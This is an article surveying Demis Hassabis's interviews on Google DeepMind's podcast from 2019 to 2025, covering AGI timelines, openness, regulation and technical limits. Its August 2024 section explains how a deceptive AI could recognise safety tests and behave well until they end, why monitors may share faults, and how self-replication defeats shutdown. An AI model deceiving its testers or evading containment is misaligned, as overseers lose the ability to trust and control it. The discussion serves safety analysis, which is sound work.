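# Demis Hassabis's interviews on Google DeepMind: The Podcast, 2019 to 2025

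## The podcast and the interviews of 2019 and 2022

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher and Nobel laureate. He founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and ran it until August 2026. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) date the company's two best-known results to 2016, when its program AlphaGo became the first to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and to 2020, when AlphaFold 2 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structures.

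The company's larger aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can. Since 2019 Hassabis has talked about that aim in four long interviews on the company's podcast with Hannah Fry, a mathematician and presenter of BBC programmes. In a fifth episode, which Google DeepMind released in November 2024, he appeared with three other scientists at a science forum.

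| Date | Episode | Length | Place in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2019 | Demis Hassabis: The interview | 37 min | Season 1, episode 8 (the last) |
| 15 March 2022 | The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis | 30 min | Season 2, episode 9 (the last) |
| 14 August 2024 | Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis | over 49 min | First interview after a break of more than two years |
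| 26 November 2024 | AI for Science with Sir Paul Nurse, Demis Hassabis, Jennifer Doudna, and John Jumper | 44 min | Episode 10 |
| 16 December 2025 | The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis | 50 min | Last episode of 2025 |

DeepMind commissions Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, according to the credits, which list Emma Yousif as commissioner and producer. In DeepMind's announcement of the second season, Fildes, Yousif and colleagues (2022) described the purpose as helping people understand the potential of AI and how researchers create it. On an older DeepMind page for the series, Hassabis hoped that listeners would get "a feeling for just how exhilarating an endeavour it is".

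These are friendly interviews. Fry ended the 2019 episode by saying that she is normally sceptical of optimistic marketing talk, but that after a year of visits to the company she would join Hassabis in his optimism. She does ask awkward questions, such as whether anyone can stop bad actors and whether DeepMind should at some point halt its work. But she seldom presses when the answer is vague, and some subjects never come up. Nine months before the first interview, *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018), a profile for The Times Magazine, had reported a dispute over medical records. The UK's Information Commissioner had censured the Royal Free Hospital in 2017 for telling patients too little before it gave their data to DeepMind. Fry did not ask about this in 2019, or about how much say Google had over the research.

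The episodes are therefore weak evidence of how safe DeepMind's products are, how well its internal safeguards work, or how far ahead of its rivals it is. They are much better evidence of what Hassabis was willing to say publicly about AGI, because he speaks at length and in his own words. The same interviewer also asks him similar questions over six years, so it is fairly easy to date changes in his answers.

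### September 2019: "The interview"

The first interview, the episode *Demis Hassabis* (17 September 2019), closed the podcast's first season, and its full transcript is public. By then, DeepMind had built AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of a game and became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against itself. DeepMind had also won a protein structure prediction competition in late 2018, two years before AlphaFold 2.

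Hassabis said he had planned his career backwards from a long-held goal of starting a company like DeepMind, asking himself what skills and experience he would need to stand a chance. At 13 he ranked second in the world at chess for his age group. At 16 he was working on Theme Park, a computer game about running an amusement park. Whipple reports that he worked on a simple AI for it that made the game respond to how people played. He then took a computer science degree at Cambridge, started his own games company and completed a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London.

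Hassabis's doctorate grew out of his work designing games. To test an idea for a game before anyone programmed it, he would imagine how a player would experience it, which felt to him much like remembering something vividly. He suspected that the brain used a single "simulation engine" for both. His supervisor, Eleanor Maguire, was a leading expert on the hippocampus, a part of the brain critical for memory. They found that people also need it to imagine things vividly. Hassabis told Fry that building memory and imagination into AI systems had been central to much of DeepMind's research since.

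Hassabis also used neuroscience to decide where to assign engineers. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The method came from engineering, and in the 1990s scientists discovered that the brain uses a form of it too. Hassabis argued that a laboratory should therefore keep working on it even if it failed at first, because the brain, "the only existence proof we have" of intelligence, shows that it must work eventually. He wanted to borrow the brain's algorithms and general architecture rather than copy it neuron by neuron, since silicon has different strengths and weaknesses from living tissue. The existence proof is the closest he came in 2019 to arguing that AGI can be built at all. It is a decent argument against anyone who thinks general intelligence is impossible in a physical system, but it has no bearing on how long the work will take or whether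 DeepMind's methods would succeed.

Hassabis said that raising money for such a project in 2010 was "impossible" by the normal route. European venture capitalists wanted ten times their money back within three to five years. He needed someone who would wait ten or twenty years for a thousandfold return, in practice a Silicon Valley billionaire. The founders spent about a year preparing to meet one, a former junior chess player whom Hassabis did not name. At a crowded party, Hassabis talked to him about chess instead of business, suggesting that the game is so good because the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but have completely different powers. The founders got half an hour the next day to pitch the company.

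#### Root node problems

DeepMind's slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and Fry asked what "everything" meant. Hassabis said he kept a working list of one to two dozen "root node problems", scientific problems whose solution would open up many others. He would not read out the list but gave one entry, cheap and clean energy. He said many poor communities lack fresh water, and desalination plants could supply it from the sea but use too much energy for poor countries to afford. If energy became cheap, the water problem would be solved "almost straight away".

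For DeepMind's part, he hoped a system like AlphaZero would find a battery 50% more efficient than current ones at a tenth of the price, or a solar material with twice the usual efficiency. He said desalination itself might also need some improvement. The example suits his argument because energy cost is the main obstacle to desalination. Plenty of social problems have other main obstacles, and he partly conceded this later in the interview when he listed inequality and the politics of climate change among his reasons for pessimism.

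#### What counts as AGI, and when

Hassabis said there was no agreed definition of AGI. He and Legg defined it as a system capable of a wide range of tasks. A human-level system would handle more or less "the full spectrum of cognitive tasks" that people can do, at least as well as they do. When Fry asked how he would know the work was done, he called that a philosophical issue and offered signposts rather than a threshold. A big one would be a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Others were natural conversation and the ability to learn abstract concepts. He said DeepMind was "nowhere near" these abilities in 2019.

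Hassabis gave no date for AGI, and Fry did not ask for one. He said AI was on the way "in the near future", but the only specific periods he mentioned were a decade or two of technical safety research and a decade to work out rules for the field.

#### Danger, caution and cooperation in 2019

Hassabis separated the problem of making an AGI do what its builders want from the problem of people misusing AI. He discussed the first only briefly, saying that researchers had to work out how to specify goals and build in values, the questions that worried the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Legg led a team at DeepMind that studied these questions, but Hassabis said much more work was needed.

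Hassabis said more about misuse, because Fry argued that a careful company cannot stop a careless or hostile one. He thought there were ways to reduce the risk. He considered existing systems too limited to be very dangerous, so the field had time to settle its principles, whether through regulation or technical means. DeepMind had committed not to work on military or surveillance applications. It was also developing what he called virtual brain analytics, tools that would let researchers look inside an artificial neural network much as a brain scanner shows which regions are active during a task. He hoped for a much better understanding of these systems within a few years, and perhaps for mathematical proofs about how to limit them.

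He found the question of openness harder. Early in the interview he defended publishing everything, arguing that science works through peer review and that a company's best protection against competitors is to innovate faster. Later he said the field would have to consider whether free exchange of knowledge was still acceptable where an algorithm had dangerous uses. He did not say at what point he would restrict it. He cited biology as a model, because scientists, regulators and the public had spent decades agreeing rules on synthetic biology, embryology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He said AI would need "that kind of coordination" over the next decade, but he proposed no treaty or new international body.

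He also argued that DeepMind had to stay ahead technically because nobody would listen to a group's views on ethics unless it was among the leaders. He is probably right about how influence works, but any laboratory that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument to justify going faster.

Hassabis explained his optimism by arguing that climate change and inequality would get worse, and that dealing with them required an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology. He saw little sign of such an improvement in human behaviour. Whipple had quoted him making the same argument, in nearly the same words, the previous December, and described his answer to fears about AI as rehearsed.

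#### What kept him awake, and what he thought about consciousness

DeepMind advertised the episode by promising that Hassabis would explain why AI keeps him up at night. He said he could barely sleep because he was "fascinated and also troubled" by the big unanswered questions, such as how the universe started and what consciousness is. He said they were like "a blaring klaxon" in his mind, and that building AI was his way of trying to answer them.

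The published transcript contains nothing else about consciousness except a mention of a book on the subject that had inspired him. According to StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), a machine transcript of the December 2025 episode, Fry told Hassabis that she had gone back to the transcript of their first interview. She recalled him saying there that he liked the theory that consciousness is a consequence of evolution. In this theory, it became an advantage at some point for our ancestors to understand the internal state of another creature, and they then turned the same ability on themselves. Hassabis did not dispute her account, and said he would love to run evolution in a simulation to study the question. Fry may have been reading a transcript of a longer recording than the one DeepMind broadcast. The evidence for his view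 is her paraphrase six years later, which says that he liked the theory but not that he defended it.

### March 2022: "The promise of AI"

The second interview closed a season that opened with AlphaFold 2, the system Hassabis later treated as proof that AI could solve root node problems. According to DeepMind's episode description, *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022), he explained why he believes AGI is possible, how to get there and which problems he hopes it will solve. The description does not give his reasons or a new definition of AGI, so his 2019 wording remains the clearest early statement of what he meant by the term. His own words on timing, danger and caution are on record, however.

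This time Fry asked him for a date. He said AGI was coming "relatively soon" and that he "wouldn't be super surprised" to see it in the next decade or two, which from March 2022 means between 2032 and 2042. He gave no probability. Legg had been more exact in "The road to AGI", a February episode of the same season, putting the chance of AGI by around 2030 at about 50-50. That was also roughly when DeepMind's original twenty-year plan would end.

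Hassabis expected the approach to be gradual, with a threshold somewhere near the end. He thought the systems would start to feel "interesting and strange" in a "middle zone" before the threshold. He would look for a truly original idea, such as a new scientific theory that turned out to hold, or for a system that came up with its own problem and wanted to solve it. The theory is close to the Nobel-level discovery he had named in 2019. The self-chosen problem is a new sign, and it concerns a system's motivation as well as its ability.

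He connected the same zone with consciousness. None of the systems DeepMind had built seemed to him sentient or aware; they were programs that execute, "albeit they learn". He could imagine that changing one day. According to one listener's account, he said it would be best to avoid creating sentient AI, at least at first, because of the ethical issues it would raise.

When asked whether an AI could have a moral compass, Hassabis preferred to speak of a value system. Any goal gives a system an incentive to act, and the more general the system, the more its goal works like a set of values. Its designers have to decide what it may and may not do, and how it should weigh side effects against its main purpose. If the purpose is to keep humans happy, they must also decide which humans, and what happiness is. He wanted philosophers, psychologists and sociologists to help with these decisions, and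 noted that people themselves have trouble agreeing on collective goals.

The best outcome Hassabis could picture was an AGI that helped cure diseases such as Alzheimer's and create a new source of renewable energy, followed by what some people call "radical abundance". He thought this end state very plausible. When Fry asked what he worried about at night, he said one of his biggest worries was what humans would do with AI on the way to AGI. His answer had previously been the mysteries of the universe. He left the choice of direction to society and governments, and said society was not ready for AGI yet.

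#### A pause, and the best mathematicians in the world

Fry then asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to stop at some point. "Potentially", Hassabis answered. He had always imagined that near the grey zone it might be best to pause "the pushing of the performance of these systems", so that researchers could analyse them in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematically what their limits were. He said the world's greatest minds should work on this together, in a kind of scientific "Avengers assembled", and that he had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao might be busy with something like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, but Hassabis considered this work "more pressing".

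This plan goes well beyond what Hassabis said about caution in 2019, when proofs were one hope among several and nobody had to stop. He did not say whether DeepMind would pause alone or whether every laboratory would have to pause together, and if so who would arrange it. Pausing alone would hand the lead to a competitor, and with it the influence he had valued so highly in 2019. Google owned DeepMind and would presumably have a view. The plan also assumes that the grey zone will be recognisable when it comes and will last long enough to get the mathematics done, and he had just said that AGI might be only ten years away. If the problem already deserved Tao's attention more than the Riemann hypothesis did, it is hard to see why the team should wait for the grey zone before assembling.

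In this interview, cooperation meant scientists working together. When Hassabis discussed timing and the pause, he did not propose an agreement between countries or mention the biology example again.

The episode ended with a story about the physicist Stephen Hawking. The only source for this is DeepMind's description, according to which Hassabis recalled a personal meeting with Hawking about the future of AI and revealed his parting message, which the description does not quote. A photograph in Whipple's profile confirms that the two men met. It shows them together in 2017, the year before Hawking died.

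## August 2024: chatbots, dangerous capabilities and a CERN for AI

Fry next interviewed Hassabis more than two years later, in Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024), which opened the podcast's third season on 14 August. Between the two interviews, OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google put Hassabis in charge of its merged AI laboratories, and the merged company, Google DeepMind, built Gemini, its own foundation model (a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses).

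Two days later Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, posted detailed notes on the episode. They mix quotation with paraphrase, so some of the wording is his rather than Hassabis's.

### Why chatbots were "unreasonably effective"

Hassabis called chatbots unreasonably effective because models trained on text had picked up concepts and a capacity for abstraction that he had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped*, it surprised him that a system "learning in an abstract domain" could infer things about the real world. In 2019 he had listed natural conversation and abstract concepts among the signposts on the way to AGI. By 2024 chatbots could converse naturally and handle at least some abstract concepts, and they had learned to do so from text, a route he had doubted.

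He explained the doubt more fully to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who met him regularly in the years after ChatGPT came out. Mallaby's account is in his book *The Infinity Machine* (2026), and UX Magazine printed the passage. An AI system of the 1990s might have a database entry stating that a dog has legs, but it could not connect the word "legs" with the legs in a picture of a dog. Researchers call this the grounding problem. Hassabis thought a system would have to act in the world, as a robot or inside a game-like simulation, before it could understand words properly. DeepMind's original business plan listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among the field's influential mistakes.

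Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons why he had been wrong. First, language was "more inherently grounded" than he had thought. The people companies hire to test chatbots have experienced the world directly, and the models learn from their feedback. Second, human life was less varied than he had assumed. He would once have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour took about 10^50 bits. But the internet holds roughly fourteen trillion words, a little over 10^13, and that seemed to be enough to capture most of it.

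The second reason is weaker than it sounds. A system can learn a domain from a tiny sample of it if the domain has patterns. AlphaGo played superbly after seeing a tiny share of the possible games of Go, but this didn't mean there were fewer possible games than people had thought. Similarly, the success of language models shows that human behaviour is more predictable than Hassabis expected, but it doesn't show how many different experiences people have. His first reason omits how much models learn from ordinary text before any tester sees them. People with bodies wrote that text, which may be most of the explanation.

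### Overhyped now, underrated later

Fry asked whether AI was overhyped or underhyped, and Hassabis said it was both. He described the AI of 2024 as overhyped, with start-ups and others claiming abilities that the technology did not have and venture capitalists chasing "crazy ideas" that were not ready. He said people underrated AGI and what would follow it, including cures for diseases, clean energy and an answer to climate change.

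He had complained about hype and grifting before, as Fortune (2024) reported in April, and he kept repeating the two-sided claim afterwards. In October he told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), that he would rather AI had stayed at "more of a scientific level" but it had become too popular for that. Quantum Zeitgeist's *DeepMind CEO Warns AI is 'Overhyped' in Short Term but 'Underestimated'* reports that he made much the same claim at a London festival in June 2025. That December he discussed with Fry whether the hype might be an investment bubble.

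The claim is hard to test because he never said where the near term ends. It is also convenient for the head of a laboratory that was behind in chatbots and had always described AGI as its real aim. Still, he was fairly candid about the products. He said current AI did not work as a digital assistant, and that the next generation would be agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy instead of only answering a prompt. DeepMind was well placed to build them by "combining AlphaGo with Gemini", that is, by joining a system that plans towards a goal to one that has broad knowledge of the world. He came closest to admitting that Gemini was behind when he said that the project was only a year old and that he hoped it would "be right at the forefront" by their next conversation.

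### A twenty-year project, on schedule

In 2010 the founders planned DeepMind as a twenty-year project. Hassabis joked that such projects usually stay twenty years away, but said this one was on track. "I wouldn't be surprised if [AGI] comes in the next decade," he said.

In 2022 he had used almost the same words about the next decade *or two*. In 2024 he dropped the second decade, which moved the far end of his range from 2042 to 2034. The two parts of his answer don't quite match, because a twenty-year project on schedule would finish in 2030. He may have meant 2030 as the target and 2034 as the date by which he expected it with some confidence, but he gave no probability for either. By December 2025 his estimate was five to ten years.

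### Proving the Riemann hypothesis and thinking of it

Hassabis also said that nobody knew how to build a system that could come up with the Riemann hypothesis or invent Go. AI could already play Go better than any person, and it was close to giving mathematicians substantial help with proofs.

Two years later AI helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hassabis was talking about where the hypothesis came from, so the proof does not refute him.

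Bernhard Riemann published it in 1859. He was studying how many prime numbers there are below a given size, and he approached the question through the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Riemann extended this function to the complex numbers and found that the points where it equals zero determine how far the true count of primes differs from a smooth estimate. He then guessed that all these zeros, apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2.

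Anyone who sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis starts with its statement. They know what would count as success, and a computer can check whether they have achieved it. Riemann had to come up with the statement himself. He had to see that a question about whole numbers was worth turning into a question about the zeros of the zeta function, and then make a guess that mathematicians would still care about more than 160 years later. Software could easily generate a million plausible statements about the zeta function, but nearly all of them would be dull, and no proof checker can pick out the deep one.

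That makes the ability hard to train as well as hard to test. AlphaZero could learn Go because every game ends in a win or a loss, and an attempted proof is either valid or invalid. A newly invented game has no such score, so people have to play it for a while to find out whether it is any good.

The two abilities overlap. A long proof usually needs new definitions and intermediate conjectures, and a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is probably good at thinking of them. But it would be using those ideas on a problem that somebody else chose. In a later debate with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis said that coming up with the question or the theory was "much harder" than solving existing conjectures, and that AI might need one or two missing ingredients to do it. The 2026 proof has made this distinction more important, because AI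 has now helped to prove the conjecture he chose as his example, but this does not show that AI could have come up with the conjecture.

### Misuse, and AI going off the rails

Hassabis told Fry there were "two cases to worry about": misuse by bad individuals or nations, and the AI itself "going off the rails" as it got closer to AGI. He said these needed different solutions but, according to Stein-Perlman, did not elaborate.

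A company can reduce misuse by controlling who gets its model and cutting off anyone who abuses it. Those controls don't address a model that pursues the wrong goal on its own, which is dangerous even if no user intends harm. Developers therefore need ways to find out what the model will do and to contain it if that would be harmful.

Hassabis acknowledged that nobody knew how to contain an AGI. He thought sandboxing (running a program in a sealed-off part of a computer) and ordinary security would be enough for intermediate systems, but not for one smarter than its makers. He expected that "when that time comes we'll have better ideas", possibly including AI tools that monitor the next version of the system. This is a hope, and it has a weakness, because a monitor trained with the same methods as the system it monitors may share its faults.

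Hassabis placed his level of worry about AI "in the middle", between famous people who say there are no risks and people like Geoffrey Hinton, who say there are a lot. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The middle of that range is very wide, and Hassabis gave no figure to narrow it. In PBS's *CEO of Google DeepMind* (2024), an interview broadcast the same week, he described his attitude with his usual phrase, "cautious optimism".

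### Why deception is the first thing to test for

Hassabis was most specific in the interview about testing. He said the field lacked good benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and he put deception at the top of the list of things to test for. If a system can deceive its testers, they cannot trust the results of any other test.

Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten is dangerous, and that a safety test catches nine in ten of the dangerous systems and passes all the safe ones. When a system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1%. But if the dangerous systems can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, they all pass and the chance stays at 10%. The testers have learned nothing, and they may be worse off because they now feel reassured.

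A system that was good enough at deception would pass a test for it. Developers can partly address this by testing early, while systems are still bad at hiding things, or by examining the inside of the network instead of its behaviour. In 2019 Hassabis had described tools for looking inside networks as virtual brain analytics, but Stein-Perlman's notes do not connect them with deception here.

After deception, Hassabis listed agency and self-replication. An agent that pursues a goal over many steps can do more damage between human checks than a chatbot. If a system can copy itself onto other computers, switching off the original does not stop the copies.

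### Open models and the one-way door

Fry asked about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Hassabis said openness was almost always good, and mentioned Google's publication of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), AlphaCode (which writes computer programs) and AlphaFold. He made an exception for dual-use technologies such as AGI, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. He wanted to keep these available to good scientists while denying access to bad actors.

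His main argument was that publishing a model is irreversible, which he called a one-way door. A company that runs a model on its own servers can "close the tap off" when somebody misuses it, but once it has published the model, "there's no pulling it back".

Hassabis now said when he would restrict openness, which he had not done in 2019. He thought open models were fine in 2024 but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once systems acted more like agents. Until then, he suggested, laboratories could publish only models about a year behind the best ones, which is roughly what DeepMind was doing with Gemma, its family of downloadable models. He favoured releasing DeepMind's best models in stages, starting with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, followed by a closed trial and then public release.

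The one-year lag is a simple rule to state and follow, but it is based on a model's age, when the danger of publishing a model depends on what it can do. If progress is fast, a year-old model can do a great deal, as the two-to-four-year warning, which covers 2026 to 2028, implies. At some point in that window, the lagging model would itself be too dangerous to release. To know when, a laboratory would need the kind of capability tests that Hassabis had just said were missing.

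### Light-footed regulation

Hassabis was pleased that governments had begun to understand AI and to set up safety institutes before the stakes got really high. But he wanted regulation to be "nimble and light-footed". He argued that rules written five years earlier would have covered something completely different from generative AI, and that in another five years the greatest risks might come from agents. He therefore wanted governments to start by updating existing rules in areas such as health and transport, as they had done for mobile phones and the internet, and by making sure that officials understood and tested the most advanced systems. Regulation aimed at those systems could start "maybe in a couple years time", once the risks were clearer.

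He added that countries would have to cooperate on standards for safety and deployment because AI is digital, so a system deployed in China would affect other countries too.

His message was much the same nearly two years later. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up.

### A CERN for AI

Fry brought up the "Avengers" from their 2022 conversation. Hassabis still thought the best path for the final few years before AGI was a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share machines that few of them could build alone. In his version, the world's top AI researchers would take the last steps to AGI together, instead of in competing companies, to make those steps safer.

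The proposal is broader than his 2022 one, in which scientists would only analyse the systems during a pause. A CERN for AI would also build them. It could improve safety in a few ways that a pause by one company could not. The participants would have no rival to beat, so they could stop and check. The people best able to find a flaw would all be looking at the same system, and governments would have one project to watch.

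He also partly answered the question of who would control AGI. He wanted different people and countries to have their own personalised systems, rather than a single AGI for everyone. Countries would first cooperate to get through the dangerous period using safe architectures, since some ways of building AGI are safe and others are not. The personalised systems would come later, all built on designs that researchers had proved to be safe. The plan therefore depends mainly on a proof that nobody had in 2024. That proof would also have to cover what happens when an owner alters the system, or the variety he wanted would bring the danger back.

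The comparison with CERN makes an AI version look easier than it would be. CERN's members were not giving up a product worth hundreds of billions of dollars when they agreed to share an accelerator, and no army was waiting for the results. CERN also took years to set up. Scientists proposed a European laboratory in 1949, governments founded it in 1954, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. If DeepMind's twenty-year plan was on schedule in August 2024, its final few years would begin around 2027, so negotiations needed to start almost immediately. The interview notes don't mention who would pay, whether China would belong, or whether Google would hand over its best model.

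### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Stein-Perlman found nothing surprising in the interview and thought Hassabis continued "to seem reasonable". But he was somewhat disappointed that Hassabis said little about risks and safety plans, and that his approach to regulation was to wait and assess. Stein-Perlman thought governments could already set up a licensing regime for large training runs, and that such a regime would not go out of date. They could also start work on "pause buttons", or make laboratories disclose more about dangerous capabilities. He added that Hassabis was no worse on this than anyone else in the industry.

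A commenter called huw was more positive about the tone, writing that it was refreshing to hear from a leader who "nominally cares about safety", does not hype his systems as AGI and speaks openly to the public.

The first complaint is partly unfair. Hassabis ranked the capabilities he wanted tested, gave a rough date after which open models would become dangerous, and admitted that nobody could contain an AGI, which is more than he had offered in either earlier interview. He did not give the kind of plan Stein-Perlman wanted, which would state what DeepMind would do if a model failed one of the tests. Some of that existed elsewhere. Two weeks later Fry interviewed Anca Dragan, who led DeepMind's work on safety and alignment, and the episode notes directed listeners to the company's Frontier Safety Framework and to a paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman's summary did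 not mention either document.

The complaint about regulation is stronger. Hassabis argued for waiting on the grounds that rules written for one kind of AI go out of date when another kind arrives. This is a good argument against detailed rules for chatbots, but a much weaker one against requiring a licence for any training run above a certain size, because the licence would apply to chatbots and agents alike. The size limit might go out of date as developers learn to get more from less computing power, but a regulator can change a number quickly. Disclosure rules hardly depend on the technology. The pause that Hassabis thought in 2022 might be necessary would be far easier to arrange if governments had built the means beforehand.

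### November 2024: the AI for Science Forum

Hassabis returned to the podcast three months later, after he and his colleague John Jumper had won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The occasion was Google's *The AI for Science Forum* (2024), which Google DeepMind held with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The 54-minute episode, Google DeepMind's *AI for Science with Sir Paul Nurse, Demis Hassabis, Jennifer Doudna* (2024), came out on 21 November. It combined a conversation between Fry and Hassabis with a session in which Jumper and two other Nobel laureates, the geneticist Paul Nurse and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, answered questions from the audience.

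The conversation was about what AI could do for science before AGI. Hassabis had told Axios in October that "we don't have to wait" for AGI, because AI could already transform drug discovery. Examples at the forum included enzymes that digest plastic and the nuclear pore complex, a huge protein assembly that controls what enters and leaves the cell nucleus. He had predicted such benefits in 2019 for root node problems, and with AlphaFold he could point to research already under way.

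He and Fry also talked about quantum computing and the surprising power of Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 mathematical model of a computer, which can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can describe. Hassabis returned to the limits of Turing machines in December 2025.

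## December 2025: what AGI still lacks and when it may come

Fry and Hassabis recorded their next long interview just after the release of Gemini 3, and Google DeepMind published it on 16 December 2025. It is the most technical of the series. Hassabis was pleased with the new model but did not call it AGI, and he spent much of the first half explaining what was missing.

### Olympiad medals and weak chess

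Fry asked how AI could win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make basic mistakes in school mathematics. According to StationLM's transcript, Hassabis thought this inconsistency was one of the main reasons AGI had not arrived. DeepMind and other groups had reached gold-medal standard on problems that only the world's best students can solve. Yet a chatbot could fail a fairly trivial logic problem if it was worded a certain way, and could not play a decent game of chess. He said people sometimes call such systems "jagged intelligences" because they perform at PhD level on some tasks and below high-school level on others. He would expect an AGI to be consistent across all tasks.

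Some of the failures have mundane causes. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, often whole words or large parts of words, so a model asked to count the letters in a word may never receive them separately. Hassabis wanted to fix such faults one by one "and then you can see what's left". This approach is sensible, but he could not know in advance how much would be left. A system that lacks some general ability would also be expected to have a long list of unrelated faults, each with its own patch.

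### Thinking time, and knowing when not to answer

By late 2025 the best models used extra computing time to reason before they answered. Hassabis said this improved the answers, but the models did not consistently use the time to check their work, either on their own or with tools. His impression was that "maybe we're only 50% of the way there."

Fry mentioned a test on which Gemini 3 still gave answers when it should have declined. Hassabis said many of the remaining hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) were of this type. He agreed with her that Gemini needed something like the confidence score that AlphaFold attaches to its predictions. Fry supposed that the model already had a probability for the next word. It does, but Hassabis said this differed from confidence in a whole statement.

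A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. Multiplying these along a sentence of *n* tokens gives

P(sentence) = P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

This is the chance that the model will produce that exact wording, not the chance that the sentence is true. If each token in a true sentence of twenty tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole sentence has a probability of only 36%, because there are many other ways to state the same fact. A false sentence can also look reliable. Suppose someone asks who wrote an obscure novel, and the most likely first name has a probability of only 10%. The model writes that name anyway, then adds a matching surname at 99%. Almost every token in the answer has a high probability, but the answer's accuracy depends on the uncertain first name.

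Checking a model's confidence was easier with AlphaFold than it is with a chatbot. AlphaFold makes one kind of prediction, and researchers could compare its confidence with structures that laboratories had already worked out. Hassabis put the number of those structures at about 150,000 in a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026). No similar set of correct answers covers everything people ask a chatbot. Hassabis compared existing systems to a person on a bad day who says the first thing that comes to mind, and he proposed having the model go back over what it had just written.

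He also wanted to train models to treat "I'm not sure" as a reasonable answer. Changing how answers are scored may be part of that. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with even a 10% chance of being right should guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

### Learning after release

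AI models stop learning once companies have trained, adjusted and released them. Hassabis called the ability to keep learning a "critical missing piece". Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, had described the same gap to Fry five days earlier in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He said nobody expects new employees to know everything on their first day, but they do have to learn the job over time.

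Legg also sketched a solution in which the system would first put new information in a searchable store, a kind of episodic memory, and a further process would later train that information into the underlying model. This requires new algorithms and a new architecture as well as more data. It would also make safety testing harder, because the model would keep changing after release and so differ from the version testers approved.

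### AlphaGo first, AlphaZero later

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games between strong human players to identify promising moves, and AlphaGo then searched ahead from those moves for the best one. AlphaZero learned without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo. Fry asked whether the models DeepMind was building for science and mathematics could also learn without human examples.

Hassabis said AI models were still at the AlphaGo stage. They learned from what people had put on the internet, as AlphaGo had learned from human games, and they reasoned before answering, as AlphaGo had searched before choosing a move. He thought the problem was that nobody could steer this reasoning as reliably as AlphaGo had steered its search, and that the limits of human knowledge were not yet holding the models back. He wanted to solve that problem before attempting a system that, like AlphaZero,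 discovers knowledge for itself.

The comparison understates how unfamiliar the remaining work is, because a game of Go has a clear winner and most questions people ask a chatbot have no clear best answer. Coding and mathematics come closest to Go. Hassabis said that models could generate almost unlimited training data in these fields, because a computer can verify the answers. An AlphaZero for mathematics is therefore much easier to imagine than one for history or medicine.

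### Genie, SIMA and the rolling ball

Hassabis said world models were probably his longest-standing passion besides AI itself. A world model learns how an environment behaves and can simulate what happens next. He still thought language contained more about the world than he had once expected, but people seldom write down how objects move through space, what something smells like or the angle of a joint. Robots need much of this information, and so do assistants built into smart glasses.

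DeepMind had connected two of its systems, Genie and SIMA. Genie generates a virtual world that a player can move around in. SIMA is an agent that plays in such worlds, including commercial games like *No Man's Sky*, and because it uses Gemini, people can give it tasks in ordinary language. Each time SIMA acted, Genie generated what came next, as it would for a human player. Hassabis thought this could become a training loop in which software set and solved millions of increasingly difficult tasks. Some of what SIMA learned might carry over to robots.

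If objects in Genie's world move wrongly, SIMA learns the wrong physics, and nothing in the loop corrects it. Fry raised this problem, and Hassabis agreed, calling it "hallucinations again". DeepMind was therefore creating a physics benchmark. It would use game engines, the software that calculates motion in video games, to produce simple scenes like those in a school laboratory, such as balls rolling down different tracks. Researchers could then test whether Genie and Veo, the company's video model, had captured Newton's three laws of motion. So far the models had only approximated them, and their output looked realistic to a casual viewer but was not accurate enough for robotics.

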